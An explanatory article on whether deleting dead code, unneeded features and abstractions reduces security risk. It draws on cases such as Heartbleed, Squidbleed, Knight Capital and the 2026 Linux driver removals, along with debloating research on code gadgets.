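# Deleting dead code and unnecessary abstractions: whether it reduces security risk, and how to review changes written by coding agents

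## What counts as dead code, an unnecessary abstraction and attack surface

Large programs accumulate code that does no useful work. Some of it can never run, and some still works but serves a feature that no user wants any more. Engineers have long deleted such code to keep programs small and easy to change. Many also delete it for security, reasoning that any code may contain an exploitable flaw and that deleting the code removes the flaw.

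Not everyone accepts that reasoning, and two developments have made the dispute more pressing. Coding agents now write a lot of new code, some of it duplicated or unused. These are AI systems that read a codebase, edit files, run tests and propose changes with little step-by-step direction. AI models have also become good at finding flaws in old code. OpenSSH is a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, and the notes to its *release 10.5* (2026) mention a large number of recent security reports, many from AI models. In several cases a second researcher later found the same bug independently, and the developers infer that attackers probably can too.

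### Dead code

Here is a short Python function with two useless lines:

```python
def price(amount):
    tax = amount * 0.2     # unused: nothing reads this value
    return amount
    print("done")          # unreachable: the function has already returned
```

The `print` line is unreachable code, because no input can make it run. The `tax` line is unused code, because it runs every time but nothing uses its result. *DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system that finds dead code with language models, counts both kinds as dead. A function that nothing calls fits both descriptions, since its definition is unused and its body can never run.

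Unreachable code can be hard to spot. MITRE's *CWE-561*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example of two functions that call each other while nothing else calls either. A search for callers finds one for each function, even though both are dead. Code that depends on a condition that can never be true is harder to detect. For example, if a program adds a fixed ending to a piece of text and then tests whether the text is empty, the test can never succeed, but a tool has to analyse the possible values to detect that. Chen and colleagues collected 62 patterns of unreachable code, most of which went undetected by both compilers and programmers' editors.

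Sources define "dead code" differently. MISRA C:2012, a rulebook for C programs in safety-critical products, reserves the term for operations that run without affecting the program's behaviour, and states that unreachable code is not dead. The aviation software standard DO-178C applies it to code that cannot run. *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (2022) points out that these two definitions are incompatible. MITRE, whose entry also defines dead code as code that can never run, acknowledged in October 2026 that people interpret the term differently and plans to work on the ambiguity. From here on, dead code means either kind, unreachable or unused.

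Dead code sometimes results from a mistake elsewhere. MITRE lists Apple's "goto fail" bug, in which a wrong jump instruction made the program skip validating a security certificate, letting an attacker intercept the connection. A tool would have been right to report the skipped check as dead, but deleting the check would not have fixed the vulnerability.

### Unneeded features and the two types of bloat

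An unneeded feature is working code that a given deployment has no use for. Suppose a hospital's image viewer can open a file format from the 1990s, and the hospital has no such files. The code that reads the format is not dead, because anyone who sends the viewer a file in that format will run it.

The literature on debloating, which means removing from a program (usually by tool) the code that its users do not need, draws a line in much the same place. *SoK: A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) separates two types of bloat:

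- **Type I bloat** is code that no intended use of the program needs. The most common case is library code that the program loads into memory and never calls. Dead code belongs here too.
- **Type II bloat** depends on what the users do. Support for an obsolete image format is bloat for the hospital and a necessity for an archive.

A tool can often find Type I bloat by tracing which functions call which. Type II bloat depends on how people use the program, and analyzing the viewer's code won't show which files the hospital receives. Tools that target Type II bloat therefore need a specification of what to keep, typically a set of test cases that someone has to write. For a file compression program, *SoK* describes an aggressive setting that keeps only the code for compressing a file and writing it to disk, and a moderate one that also keeps decompression and the integrity test.

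### Copies and layers

Duplicated code is a separate matter again, because every copy may be in use. A code clone is a piece of code that repeats another, and researchers commonly sort clones into four types, which Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, set out by how far the copy has drifted from the original. Take a function that adds up a list:

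```python
def total(nums):               # the original
    s = 0
    for n in nums:
        s = s + n
    return s

def total(nums):               # Type 1: only comments or layout differ
    s = 0   # running sum
    for n in nums: s = s + n
    return s

def add_up(prices):            # Type 2: names, types or fixed values differ too
    t = 0
    for p in prices:
        t = t + p
    return t

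def add_up(prices):            # Type 3: some statements differ as well
    t = 0
    for p in prices:
        t = t + p
    print(t)
    return t

def grand_total(items):        # Type 4: other code, same job
    return sum(items)
```

Clones make code harder to maintain because a programmer who fixes a flaw in one copy has to know about the others. Type 4, the semantic clone, is the hardest to find because the copies have so little text in common. Detection tools are also more fragile than their benchmark results suggest. Xu and colleagues rewrote test programs without changing their behavior. Before the rewrites, 25 pairings of a detector with a dataset scored above 90% on F1, which combines missed clones and false alarms. When the researchers applied all the rewrites together, 21 of those pairings lost at least ten points.

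An unnecessary abstraction is a layer, wrapper, interface or option that serves no present need. The usual example is an interface, a description of what some component must be able to do, with only one component behind it:

```python
class Storage:                     # "anything that can save data"
    def save(self, data): ...

class DiskStorage(Storage):        # the only thing that does
    def save(self, data):
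        write_file(data)
```

If the program only saves to disk, the rest of its code could call `write_file` directly. The layer is not dead code either, because `DiskStorage` runs whenever the program saves something. Whether the layer is unnecessary is a judgement, since a team that will add cloud storage next month has a reason to keep it.

Abstractions can also hide dead code. The Go Blog's *Finding unreachable functions with deadcode* describes a small program in the Go language with a greeting interface and two types that implement it, one saying hello and the other goodbye. Tracing forward from the program's starting point shows that it never creates anything of the second type, so the type, its method and the goodbye function can be deleted, leaving an interface with a single implementation. The function looks necessary because the second type needs it to satisfy the interface.

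### Why some programs ship their dead code

Dead code in the source doesn't always end up in the program people run. The compiler, which translates source code into an executable file, and the linker, which joins the pieces, can both drop code the program never uses. GoLab's *Getting the most out of dead code elimination* explains that Go's linker marks everything the program can call, directly or indirectly, from its entry point and leaves out the rest. Debloating tools mostly leave dead code alone because compilers and interpreters already remove it very effectively, according to *SoK*. An attacker can't use a function that the linker dropped, but programmers still have to read it in the source.

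Dead code can remain even in compiled programs. The C standard allows compilers to remove unreachable code but doesn't require it. In Go, the linker may remove less dead code when a program uses reflection, which lets a running program inspect its own parts and pick a function by name, because the linker can't determine which functions the program will call.

Dead code is a bigger problem in web applications because the browser typically receives JavaScript as source code, including whatever the page never uses. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (Malavolta, Nirghin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three functions. The page calls the first, which sets a timer to call the second six seconds later. Nothing calls the third, but the browser still downloads and parses all three. Much of this unused code comes from frameworks, since a site may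 use only a small part of one.

Developers can remove dead code before sending a page's JavaScript by using tree shaking, which keeps only the functions a tool can trace from the starting point. This works only if they have divided their code into modules and written the import and export statements carefully. Tracing is also difficult in JavaScript because many function calls depend on events that happen while the page runs. Dead code also occurs in other languages. Malavolta and colleagues cite one study in which developers removed 30% of the files in part of an industrial PHP web application because the files were dead, and another that found 25% of the methods dead in an industrial application built on Microsoft's .NET.

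Libraries pose a different difficulty because they have no starting point. A library is a collection of functions for other programs to call, and its developers cannot know which ones those programs will use. The Go Blog notes that its tool cannot start from a library for this reason, though it can start from the library's tests. A function that one program needs may also be Type I bloat in another.

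### Attack surface and reachability

The attack surface is the part of a program that an attacker can send input to or otherwise act on. Published definitions vary, which affects whether deleting code reduces it. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. Deleting a function deep inside the program doesn't change the attack surface under that definition. Howard's *Attack Surface*, a 2004 article for Microsoft developers, includes the code itself along with interfaces, services and protocols, and emphasizes whatever a user can reach without logging in. Deleting the same function may reduce the attack surface under his definition.

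A simple server shows why the login matters:

```python
def handle(request):
    header = parse_header(request)      # runs for anyone who connects
    if not logged_in(header):
        return "Please log in"
    return export_report(request)       # runs only after login

def import_old_format(data):            # nothing calls this
    ...
```

Anyone on the internet can reach a flaw in `parse_header`. An attacker needs an account or a way around the login to reach one in `export_report`. A flaw in `import_old_format` is unreachable as long as the rest of the program works correctly. Howard describes a hypothetical program with one entry point for anonymous users and another for administrators only. He expects an attacker to use the anonymous one, because anyone who can use the other is already an administrator.

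Reachability is whether, and under what conditions, an attacker's input can cause a piece of code to run. The conditions come in degrees. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has published a list of reasons that a supplier can give for declaring a product unaffected by a known flaw, and the reasons in CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) make a rough ladder:

| Why the flaw does no harm | Example |
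|---|---|
| The component is absent | A product with no Java in it cannot have the Log4j flaw, which was in a Java library |
| The component is there, the flawed code is not | The compiler stripped out the function |
| The flawed code is there but never runs | A program uses the OpenSSL library only for random numbers, so it never calls the code with the Heartbleed flaw |
| The code runs, but an attacker cannot influence it | A logging routine runs only when hardware fails |
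| An attacker can influence it, but a protection stands in the way | Earlier code cleans the input |

Deletion moves a flaw to one of the top two rows. The third row is less secure than it looks, because MITRE warns that an attacker who has already exploited another flaw, such as a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory), may be able to redirect the program into dead code. CISA likewise tells suppliers not to assume a single path of execution, though its document doesn't cover attacks that chain several flaws together.

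Gating belongs in the bottom two rows. It means leaving code in place and putting a check in front of it, such as a login or a setting. Microsoft gated PCT, an old encryption protocol, by turning it off in Windows Server 2003. When a flaw in PCT became known in 2004, the flawed code was still in the product, but Howard reports that the default installation was unaffected. OpenSSH 10.5 made a smaller change of this kind. When someone tries to log in with a cryptographic key, the server now checks that the administrator allows that type of key before parsing it. A stranger's key of a forbidden type no longer reaches the parser, which removes at least some parsing code from the attack surface before login.

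### From an agent's edit to a merge

Most teams do not let anyone, human or AI, edit the shared codebase directly. A coding agent works on a separate copy, where it edits files and runs tests. It then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that shows the lines added and removed, usually with a description of their purpose. Automated checks build the program, rerun the tests and often scan for known kinds of mistake. A reviewer reads the change and may send it back. If the team requires a particular person's consent, that person is the approver. To merge a change is to accept it into the shared codebase, which the next release will come from.

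The Go tool for finding dead code went through much the same process, though a human wrote it. Donovan (2023), in *[tools] cmd/deadcode* uploaded the first version for review and noted that it still lacked tests and a formal proposal for the new command. The change had a basic test by the time it was merged, and the record of Go's *internal/cmd/deadcode* lists the automated test runner and the colleague who reviewed it.

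An approver may see pull requests that add unneeded code and others that remove it. There are three views on how to handle such code. The first is to delete it, because any line may contain a flaw and unneeded code has no benefit to justify that risk. The second is to restrict what attackers can reach, because a flaw they can't reach does little harm, however large the program is. The third is to be careful about what you delete, because a deletion can break working software or remove a protection that seemed to do nothing.

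## The view that less code means fewer ways in

Supporters of deletion argue that programmers make mistakes at some rate per line, so a longer program contains more mistakes, some of which attackers can exploit. Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis (2019), in *Less is More*, cite a 2004 estimate of 1 to 25 bugs per thousand lines of industrial code. On that estimate, a 10,000-line feature contains 10 to 250 bugs, even if its owner doesn't need it.

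Deleting a feature removes all of its flaws, including those nobody has found yet, whereas a patch repairs one known flaw. This advantage matters more when attackers can search code for flaws with little effort.

A bug rate doesn't tell you how many of the bugs an attacker could use, though, so supporters usually argue from cases.

### Flaws in features that hardly anyone uses

The best-known case is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many servers use to encrypt connections with a protocol called TLS. In 2014 OpenSSL supported a TLS extension called heartbeat, in which one side sends a short message and the other sends it back to show that the connection is still alive. The message includes its own length, and OpenSSL didn't check that the length was correct. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive those bytes followed by whatever was next to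 them in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

The OpenSSL advisory (2014) attributes the flaw to a missing bounds check that could expose up to 64 kilobytes of memory. Only the 1.0.1 and 1.0.2-beta releases were affected. For people who could not upgrade at once, the advisory recommended removing the heartbeat feature by rebuilding the library without it.

Few people would have missed the heartbeat extension. Zauner (2015), in *Remove Heartbeat Extension entirely*, told OpenSSL's developers that he had talked extensively to cryptographers and implementers and knew of no use for heartbeats in DTLS, a version of TLS for connections that can lose data. OpenSSL dropped DTLS heartbeats in 2019, five years after Heartbleed. The changelog entry in Levitte (2019), in *[openssl] master update* gives the reasons as "very little usage" and no apparent valuable purpose.

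Böck (2024), an independent security researcher, complained on a security mailing list that OpenSSL still tended to ship such "bloat". His main example was NPN, a way for two computers to agree on which protocol to use. A replacement became a standard in 2014, but OpenSSL kept the old NPN code, and a vulnerability turned up in it a decade later.

Squidbleed, from 2026, is a case where the feature was once useful. Squid is a web proxy, a program that fetches web pages on behalf of many users, often in a school or a company. It can also fetch files over FTP, an old file transfer protocol, and it turns the FTP server's list of files into a web page. Lam (2026), in *Squidbleed (CVE-2026-47729)*, traces the flaw to a change from January 1997. Servers running NetWare, a network operating system of the time, put several spaces before each file name, so Squid's developers added a loop to skip them.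 Simplified, it looks like this:

```c
while (strchr(" \t\n\r", *p))   // is this character a space?
    ++p;                        // if so, move to the next one
```

In C, a piece of text ends with a marker, and `strchr` counts that marker as part of the text it searches. If an attacker's server sends a line with no file name, the loop treats the marker as another space and continues into the memory after it. Squid reuses blocks of memory without clearing them, so that memory may contain part of another user's web request, including a password. Squid then shows this data to the attacker as a file name.

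Lam found the bug with Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, after asking it to look more closely at Squid's FTP code. Two other researchers reported it independently, one of them six weeks before Lam. The fix checks for the marker first.

Lam advised turning FTP off. Chrome dropped FTP years ago, so most organisations that run Squid have almost no legitimate FTP traffic, and turning it off "removes this entire attack surface for free". Lam also suggests that maintainers occasionally ask a language model which features they can safely drop, because "dead code that nobody uses is still code that can be exploited". Squid's FTP support is an unneeded feature rather than dead code, since it runs whenever someone requests an FTP address. A model that reads only the code would also miss Lam's evidence, which came from browsers.

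The damage from Squidbleed was limited because most web traffic is encrypted, and Squid usually passes it along without being able to read it. The attacker also has to be a trusted client of the proxy, according to Squid's advisory, Jeffries (2026), in *[ADVISORY] SQUID-2026:4 Memory disclosure in FTP gateway*. The advisory's workaround is a few lines of configuration that refuse FTP requests, with an optional list of trusted servers. This gating would have blocked the attack without anyone deleting the parser.

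### Old code that a later change switches back on

Supporters of deletion also argue that unused code may not stay unused. The standard example is an accident at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, that involved no attacker. The SEC, a US financial regulator, describes the accident in detail in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders even after the customer's order was filled.

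In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors. An order carried a yes-or-no flag that had once switched on Power Peg, and the programmers reused it to switch on the new code. They meant to delete Power Peg in the same release. But a technician failed to copy the release to one of the eight servers, which left the same flag with two meanings:

```python
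# On seven servers
if order.flag:
    retail_program(order)

# On the eighth
if order.flag:
    power_peg(order)     # no longer stops when the order is filled
```

The eighth server received 212 customer orders on the morning of August 1. It sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes, resulting in 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million.

If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the eighth server would have had no old code to run. That is a good reason to delete code when people stop using it, while someone still remembers what it does. The accident is also a reason to deploy carefully, because it happened during the release that was supposed to delete the code. A new flag would have prevented it too. The SEC faulted Knight for not requiring anyone to check the technician's work and for having no written rule about testing unused code on live servers. Knight's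 systems also sent staff 97 emails before the market opened, with an error that mentioned Power Peg, and nobody acted on them.

### Flaws that come with other people's code

Programmers rarely write a whole web application themselves. They install packages, which are ready-made libraries, and usually get the whole package even if they need only one function. Each package may introduce flaws and may depend on other packages.

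Amin Azad and colleagues give an example from Symfony, a PHP web framework. Symfony supported an old request header associated with IIS, Microsoft's web server. By adding this header, an attacker could make Symfony act on a different address from the one in the request and so bypass access controls. The faulty code had come from another framework, Zend. Drupal, a content management system, used parts of Symfony and had the same vulnerability. A Drupal site could therefore be open to attack through support for a header it had never used.

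Some packages should not be on a public website. A flaw in certain versions of PHPUnit, a tool for testing PHP code, let attackers run their own commands on a server if a configuration mistake had left PHPUnit's folder open to the web. Amin Azad and colleagues found that official downloads of two popular applications, phpMyAdmin 4.7.0 and Magento 2.0.5, contained packages meant only for developers. phpMyAdmin had stopped including them by version 4.8.3.

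### How many known flaws disappear with the code

The same researchers were the first to measure how debloating affects the security of web applications. They chose four PHP applications: phpMyAdmin (database management), MediaWiki (wikis), WordPress (blogs) and Magento (online shops). They looked up serious vulnerabilities reported since 2013 and found the lines of code responsible for each. Doing this by hand was slow, so they stopped at about 20 per application, starting with the most severe, for a total of 69.

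To decide which code was in use, they needed a picture of what users do. They built it from four sources:

- 46 online tutorials, which they turned into 302 scripted tasks such as creating a database or publishing a post
- a program that clicked and typed at random for 12 hours as each kind of user
- a crawler that followed links
- a vulnerability scanner that sent malicious input

A profiler recorded every line that ran on the server. The researchers then removed the code that had not run, in two ways. The cautious method deleted only files in which no line had run. The more aggressive method also deleted unused functions from the remaining files. The researchers replaced each removed piece with a placeholder that would stop the application and log the event if anything called it. They then reran the tutorials and the random clicking to check that no placeholder was called.

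Deleting files removed 33.1% of the code on average, and deleting functions as well raised that to 46.8%. Packages accounted for a lot of it. In the three applications that used them, at least 84% of the package code went, and in phpMyAdmin 38 of the 45 packages went entirely. The effect on known vulnerabilities varied much more:

| Application | Vulnerabilities studied | Removed with unused files | Removed with unused files and functions |
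|---|---|---|---|
| phpMyAdmin | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| MediaWiki | 21 | 8 | 10 |
| WordPress | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Magento | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| All four | 69 | 13 | 27 |

The aggressive method removed 39% of the vulnerabilities. This count is conservative because it includes a vulnerability only if all of the code behind it was removed. The researchers also tried eight working attacks on the debloated applications, and four failed. Debloating also removed some of the code that attackers string together to exploit other flaws.

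WordPress did badly because most of its vulnerabilities were in core code that every site needs, such as the code for logging in and posting comments. All three cryptographic flaws in the study remained for a similar reason. In phpMyAdmin, by contrast, several flaws were in obscure features, such as importing ZIP files or copying table definitions.

These results support deletion, but less strongly than the headline figures suggest. Removing nearly half the code eliminated somewhat less than half of the known serious vulnerabilities, so the unused code doesn't seem to have been more dangerous per line than the rest. The unused code may look safer than it was, since researchers probably spend more time searching code that people use. Some of the removed code was also harmless. About 15% of the files removed from Magento 2.0.5 were tests, which an attacker can't normally reach. phpMyAdmin,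 the application with the best result, requires a login for all of its features.

The usage data was also artificial. Real users might need features that no tutorial covers, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out. On the other hand, their use of a vulnerability scanner kept some code that only an attacker would trigger, which probably lowered the number of flaws removed.

### What Linux deleted in 2026

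Code that stays in a program also needs work. When a shared function changes, someone has to update everything that calls it, and when a bug report comes in, someone has to read it. Jakub Kicinski, a maintainer of the networking code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, described this work for CAIF, a protocol for talking to one company's phone modems (*caif: remove CAIF NETWORK LAYER*, 2026). The company closed its modem business in 2013, but developers made 200 changes to the CAIF code over the next 13 years. Of these, 71 kept it in step with changes elsewhere in the kernel, only 21 were marked as fixes, and most of the rest were tidying up. Kicinski then saw three security reports about the code in ten days of April 2026.

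CAIF's removal was one of several that month. On April 21 another networking maintainer proposed removing 27,646 lines of code (Lunn (2026), in *[PATCH net 00/18] Remove a number of ISA and PCMCIA Ethernet drivers*). Most of it was drivers, the code that operates a piece of hardware, for network cards from the last century. Lunn wrote that the drivers had been little trouble until recently, but now "newbies" with AI and fuzzers (tools that feed a program random input to make it fail) kept finding problems in them. Lunn saw little sense in fixing code that might have no users.

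One of the users who came forward looked after several hundred industrial PCs that used a 3Com card on Lunn's list, and updated their kernels about once a year. Lunn first suggested staying on an older kernel with support until December 2028. The user replied that broken PCs get replaced with newer ones, which need a newer kernel, and Lunn took that driver off the list. Others pointed out that hobbyists still ran the cards in old non-PC machines. One Debian developer proposed ignoring the AI reports, because nobody would connect such a machine directly to the internet.

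Kicinski collected the deletions into a single request. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on what goes into it, accepted the request for Linux 7.1 (*Pull networking deletions from Jakub Kicinski*). It included twelve of Lunn's eighteen patches and removed CAIF, ISDN (digital telephone lines), amateur radio protocols, and many drivers and protocols for ATM, an older telecoms technology. According to Vanek in *Linux 7.1 is yanking ham radio, ISDN, and ATM*, the total was 138,161 lines.

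Kicinski's reasons were mostly about the maintainers' workload. He wrote that each piece of old code needed a dedicated owner or had to go if the developers were to have a chance of surviving the "LLM-pocalypse". The code for NFC, the short-range radio in contactless cards, had been just as much of a burden, but it stayed because someone volunteered to help with it. For ISDN, Kicinski noted that none of the current maintainers knew the code and that AI tools would "have a field day finding bugs here". He kept a copy outside the kernel for anyone who still needed it. *Kernel code removals driven by LLM-created security reports* (2026) quotes the explanation in the amateur radio patch, which was that the maintainers had to move the code out "to protect our sanity".

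So the Linux removals are weaker evidence for the security argument than they first appear. Nobody measured whether they made the kernel harder to attack. Lunn did write that dropping the drivers was "reducing our surface area", but the surrounding sentences are about how much code is open to AI-written patches. Lunn also told the owner of the industrial PCs that "security is not an issue" for those machines.

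Deleting an old driver can still improve security indirectly. Lunn expected the flood of patches to overload the maintainers, who would then review old drivers less carefully and let bad changes through. Work on a driver for a card from 1995 also takes time away from code that millions of people run. Deleting the driver frees that time, whether or not an attacker could ever have exploited the driver.

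Daniel Palmer, who works on Linux for very old processors, complained on April 24 that users had not had enough time to come forward. Torvalds (2026), in *Networking deletions for 7.1*, doubted that there would ever be enough time, and said developers could easily restore individual drivers that turned out to have users. Lunn had split the removals into one patch per driver to make this easy. In June, another developer wanted to remove more old drivers all at once, and Lunn asked for one patch per driver again. Lunn added that some drivers the maintainers had discussed removing still had users, and that one had found a new maintainer.

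### Whether the reported bugs were real

The deletions removed real flaws if the AI tools were finding them in old drivers, but mainly got rid of a source of spam if the tools were producing nonsense. Accounts differ on this. Vanek calls the reports bogus, and Tom's Hardware described the defects as theoretical.

The maintainers' own statements are more mixed. Greg Kroah-Hartman has been on the kernel's security team since 2005. In an undated post as gregkh, he complained of seeing several AI-found "security bugs" a week that were totally false because the tool could not read C code properly. Lunn worried about fixes for problems that were "theoretical rather than actual". But Kicinski, in his notes, treats the bugs as real and the shortage of people to fix them as the problem.

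By May, Torvalds was complaining about duplicate reports instead. *Linus Does Not Want Your AI Vibes in security@kernel.org* (2026) quotes him calling the security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. Maintainers spent their time telling reporters that someone had fixed the bug a week earlier. The duplicates were a nuisance, but they presumably described real bugs, since someone had already fixed them.

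Later figures also suggest that many of the bugs were real but minor. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* cites a report on a slide that Kroah-Hartman prepared for a talk in September 2026. Each kernel release used to fix around 500 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), but the number had risen to close to 2,000 as AI models worked through the code. Most were lower priority, often in old or obscure drivers.

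Old drivers contain many flaws, as supporters of deletion would predict. But if most of those flaws have little impact, deleting the drivers will reduce the number of CVEs more than it reduces security risk.

### Whether AI makes deletion unnecessary

Thain (2026), replying to Lunn's proposal, wrote that "AI helps find issues but AI also helps resolve issues". He saw little sense in removing a driver over bugs that an AI had noticed but no user had. If repairs become easy enough, the owner of an old feature could keep it and let a model maintain it.

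For now, somebody still has to check the repair. Lunn complained that newcomers were sending AI-written fixes without being able to judge whether they were good. Kroah-Hartman, in *LLMs and the kernel security process*, estimates that even the best models are wrong a quarter of the time. The kernel's security team now asks people who report a bug to include a first attempt at a patch, and it has funding for a full-time developer. That makes repairs less work for the team, but a driver with no owner still has nobody who can test a patch on the actual card.

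Another difficulty is how quickly flaws can be found and exploited. Kroah-Hartman's slides describe an exercise in which AI examined 200 targets in three days for $10,000 and produced 108 confirmed critical findings, at less than $100 each. According to the slides, the average time before attackers exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to 5 days in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2026. The negative number implies that attacks now tend to start before the flaw is public or has a patch.

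Releasing the fix for Squidbleed took much longer than writing it. A developer posted the fix on April 17, 2026, the same day as Lam's report, but the release containing it came out on June 8. Many users will take far longer to install it. Lam once came across a nearly ten-year-old version of Squid on an aeroplane's wifi. Writing the patch faster would not help those passengers, and neither would deleting FTP support from Squid today, because either change has to reach users in a new release. Users who had already turned FTP off were safe all along.

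A proof could do more than a patch, because it can rule out a whole class of mistakes, including undiscovered ones. Anthropic has produced proofs for 123 libraries, which suggests proofs are becoming practical for ordinary software. A proof that Squid's parser never reads past the end of its text would have prevented Squidbleed and let people keep using FTP.

But a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to state. Power Peg sent valid orders and failed to stop, without misusing memory. A proof would have caught that only if someone had written down when it should stop and kept checking after the change in 2005. Unused code needs these repeated checks too. After each of the 71 changes that kept CAIF compatible with the rest of the kernel, someone would have had to check that the proof still held, for a modem protocol that had probably lost its last user years before.

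## The view that what attackers can reach matters more than size

Heartbleed came from one missing check and Squidbleed from a two-line loop. A driver for a network card from 1995 may have thousands of lines, but most computers will never run it. Supporters of this view conclude that line count is a poor measure of risk, and that engineers should ask which lines an attacker can cause to run.

OpenSSH's program for creating keys had a bug that freed the same memory twice, a mistake that sometimes lets an attacker take over a program. But in its announcement of version 10.5, OpenSSH (2026) describes this bug as "impossible to reach outside of a test harness", so fixing it made no practical difference to anyone's security. In the notes for version 10.6, OpenSSH (2026) says that many bug reports from AI models turn out to have no security impact once the developers consider what an attacker could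 realistically do.

### A simple model of risk

A flaw does harm only if it exists, an attacker can reach it and somebody exploits it. Adding this up over every flaw that a program might contain gives the expected harm:

```
expected harm = the sum, over all possible flaws, of
    the chance that the flaw exists
  × the chance that an attacker can reach it, if it exists
  × the chance that somebody exploits it, if they can reach it
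  × the harm that results
```

Deleting code sets the first chance to zero for every flaw in that code. Gating leaves the first chance alone and lowers the second.

As an illustration, suppose a server program has 100,000 lines and one flaw per 10,000 lines, or about 10 flaws in total. Anyone who connects can run 8,000 of the lines before logging in. Another 72,000 lines run only for people with an account, and no input can reach the remaining 20,000. If flaws are equally common everywhere, strangers can reach 0.8 flaws on average. Suppose also that a successful attack costs $1 million, and that the chance that someone exploits a flaw is 10% if strangers can reach it and 1% if only account holders can.

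| Change | Expected flaws in the program | Expected flaws strangers can reach | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.8 | $152,000 |
| Delete the 20,000 unreachable lines | 8 | 0.8 | $152,000 |
| Put 5,000 of the 8,000 exposed lines behind the login | 10 | 0.3 | $107,000 |
| Delete those 5,000 lines instead | 9.5 | 0.3 | $102,000 |

The $152,000 is 0.8 × 10% × $1 million for the flaws that outsiders can reach, plus 7.2 × 1% × $1 million for the flaws behind the login. Deleting a fifth of the program doesn't change what outsiders can exploit. Putting 5,000 lines behind the login cuts the exposed flaws by more than half without shortening the program. Deleting those 5,000 lines is slightly better, because account holders can exploit flaws behind the login.

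The model understates the risk of unreachable code if it assumes that nobody will ever reach it. If there is a 5% chance that a later change, or an attacker who has already exploited another flaw, exposes the 20,000 lines to strangers, those lines add 2 × 5% × 10% × $1 million, or $10,000, to the expected harm. Deleting them would avoid that expected harm, but the reduction per line is a twentieth of that from deleting exposed code.

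Nobody knows these numbers for a real program. Flaws also aren't equally common everywhere, and code that parses messages from other computers, where Heartbleed and Squidbleed occurred, probably has more of them than other code. The model is still useful for comparing remedies, because an engineer who uses it has to name which factor a change would reduce.

### Why patching falls behind

The chance that somebody exploits a reachable flaw seems to be rising. On November 5, 2026, OpenSSH's developers released an emergency fix one day after learning of the problem. Damien Miller, one of the developers, explained that AI agents had recently rediscovered several already reported bugs, "sometimes within hours", so he now considers it dangerous to keep a bug secret for long while preparing a fix (reprinted in Hansteen, 2026, *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released*).

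Fixing vulnerabilities is also slower than finding them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had told 680 open-source projects about 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). Others may have been patched without Anthropic's knowledge.

Rohlf (2026), a security engineer at Anthropic, bases the argument in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* on this kind of backlog. Fixing a critical flaw "tells you nothing about the vulnerabilities that remain", whereas restricting access to a piece of code makes every flaw in it harder to reach, including flaws that attackers may already be exploiting. Deleting the code has the same advantage, but a maintainer can restrict access even when some users still need the feature.

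### Gadgets, or code that an attacker can reuse

Unreachable code can still help an attacker who has exploited a buffer overflow. Such an attacker could once write their own instructions into memory and make the program run them. Modern systems usually prevent this by refusing to run instructions from memory that the program can write to, so the attacker has to reuse instructions already in the program, which can include unreachable code.

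They do this with gadgets, which are short sequences of instructions that typically end in a return. A return normally sends the processor back to the function that made the call, using an address stored in an area of memory called the stack. An attacker who can overwrite the stack fills it with the addresses of gadgets. Each gadget performs a small operation, such as loading a number, and its return starts the next gadget.

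Any code in memory can supply gadgets, including functions that nothing calls. On the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, an attacker can even start in the middle of an instruction, because instructions there vary in length. These seven bytes come from libcurl, a library for transferring data:

```
bytes:                   48 83 c4 18 5b 5d c3

read from the first:     add rsp, 0x18         (48 83 c4 18)
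                         pop rbx               (5b)
                         pop rbp               (5d)
                         ret                   (c3)

read from the fourth:    sbb [rbx+0x5d], bl    (18 5b 5d)
                         ret                   (c3)
```

The first reading is what the compiler intended. The second changes a value in memory, which no programmer asked for at that point.

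Developers of debloating tools could easily use gadget counts to measure security, because a free program can list every gadget in an executable file. They counted gadgets before and after debloating and reported the difference. *Is Less Really More?* (Brown and Pande, 2019) cites three tools whose developers reported average reductions in gadget count of 20%, 54% and 71% as security improvements.

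Brown and Pande object that an attacker doesn't need many gadgets. One gadget that adds two numbers is enough, so removing 499 of 500 such gadgets makes no difference. They also think "attack surface" is the wrong name for a collection of gadgets, because gadgets are like a set of instructions for someone who is already inside a program, and are neither flaws nor ways in.

### Fewer gadgets, but sometimes more useful ones

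To test the count, Brown and Pande made 21 debloated versions of 13 programs. They made 12 with their own tool, CARVE, which deletes code that a programmer has labelled as part of a particular feature. They used it on four programs, including libcurl and the file server Bftpd, to remove a few features, a moderate number, or nearly all of them. For the other nine, they used CHISEL on small command-line programs such as `grep` and `tar`. CHISEL keeps deleting pieces of a program as long as the result passes a test script.

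The researchers then sorted the gadgets by the kind of operation each could perform. A practical attack needs 11 kinds, or 35 if it must also work when the system loads code at random addresses, a defence known as ASLR. A third measure used the 17 kinds that suffice for any computation. Brown and Pande also counted some rare gadgets separately, such as those that make system calls (requests to the operating system).

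The total number of gadgets fell in all 21 versions, but at least a third of the gadgets in each version were new because the compiler translates the shortened source code differently. In one libcurl function, deleting eight lines let the compiler merge three blocks of instructions and reorder them, which removed one gadget and created two.

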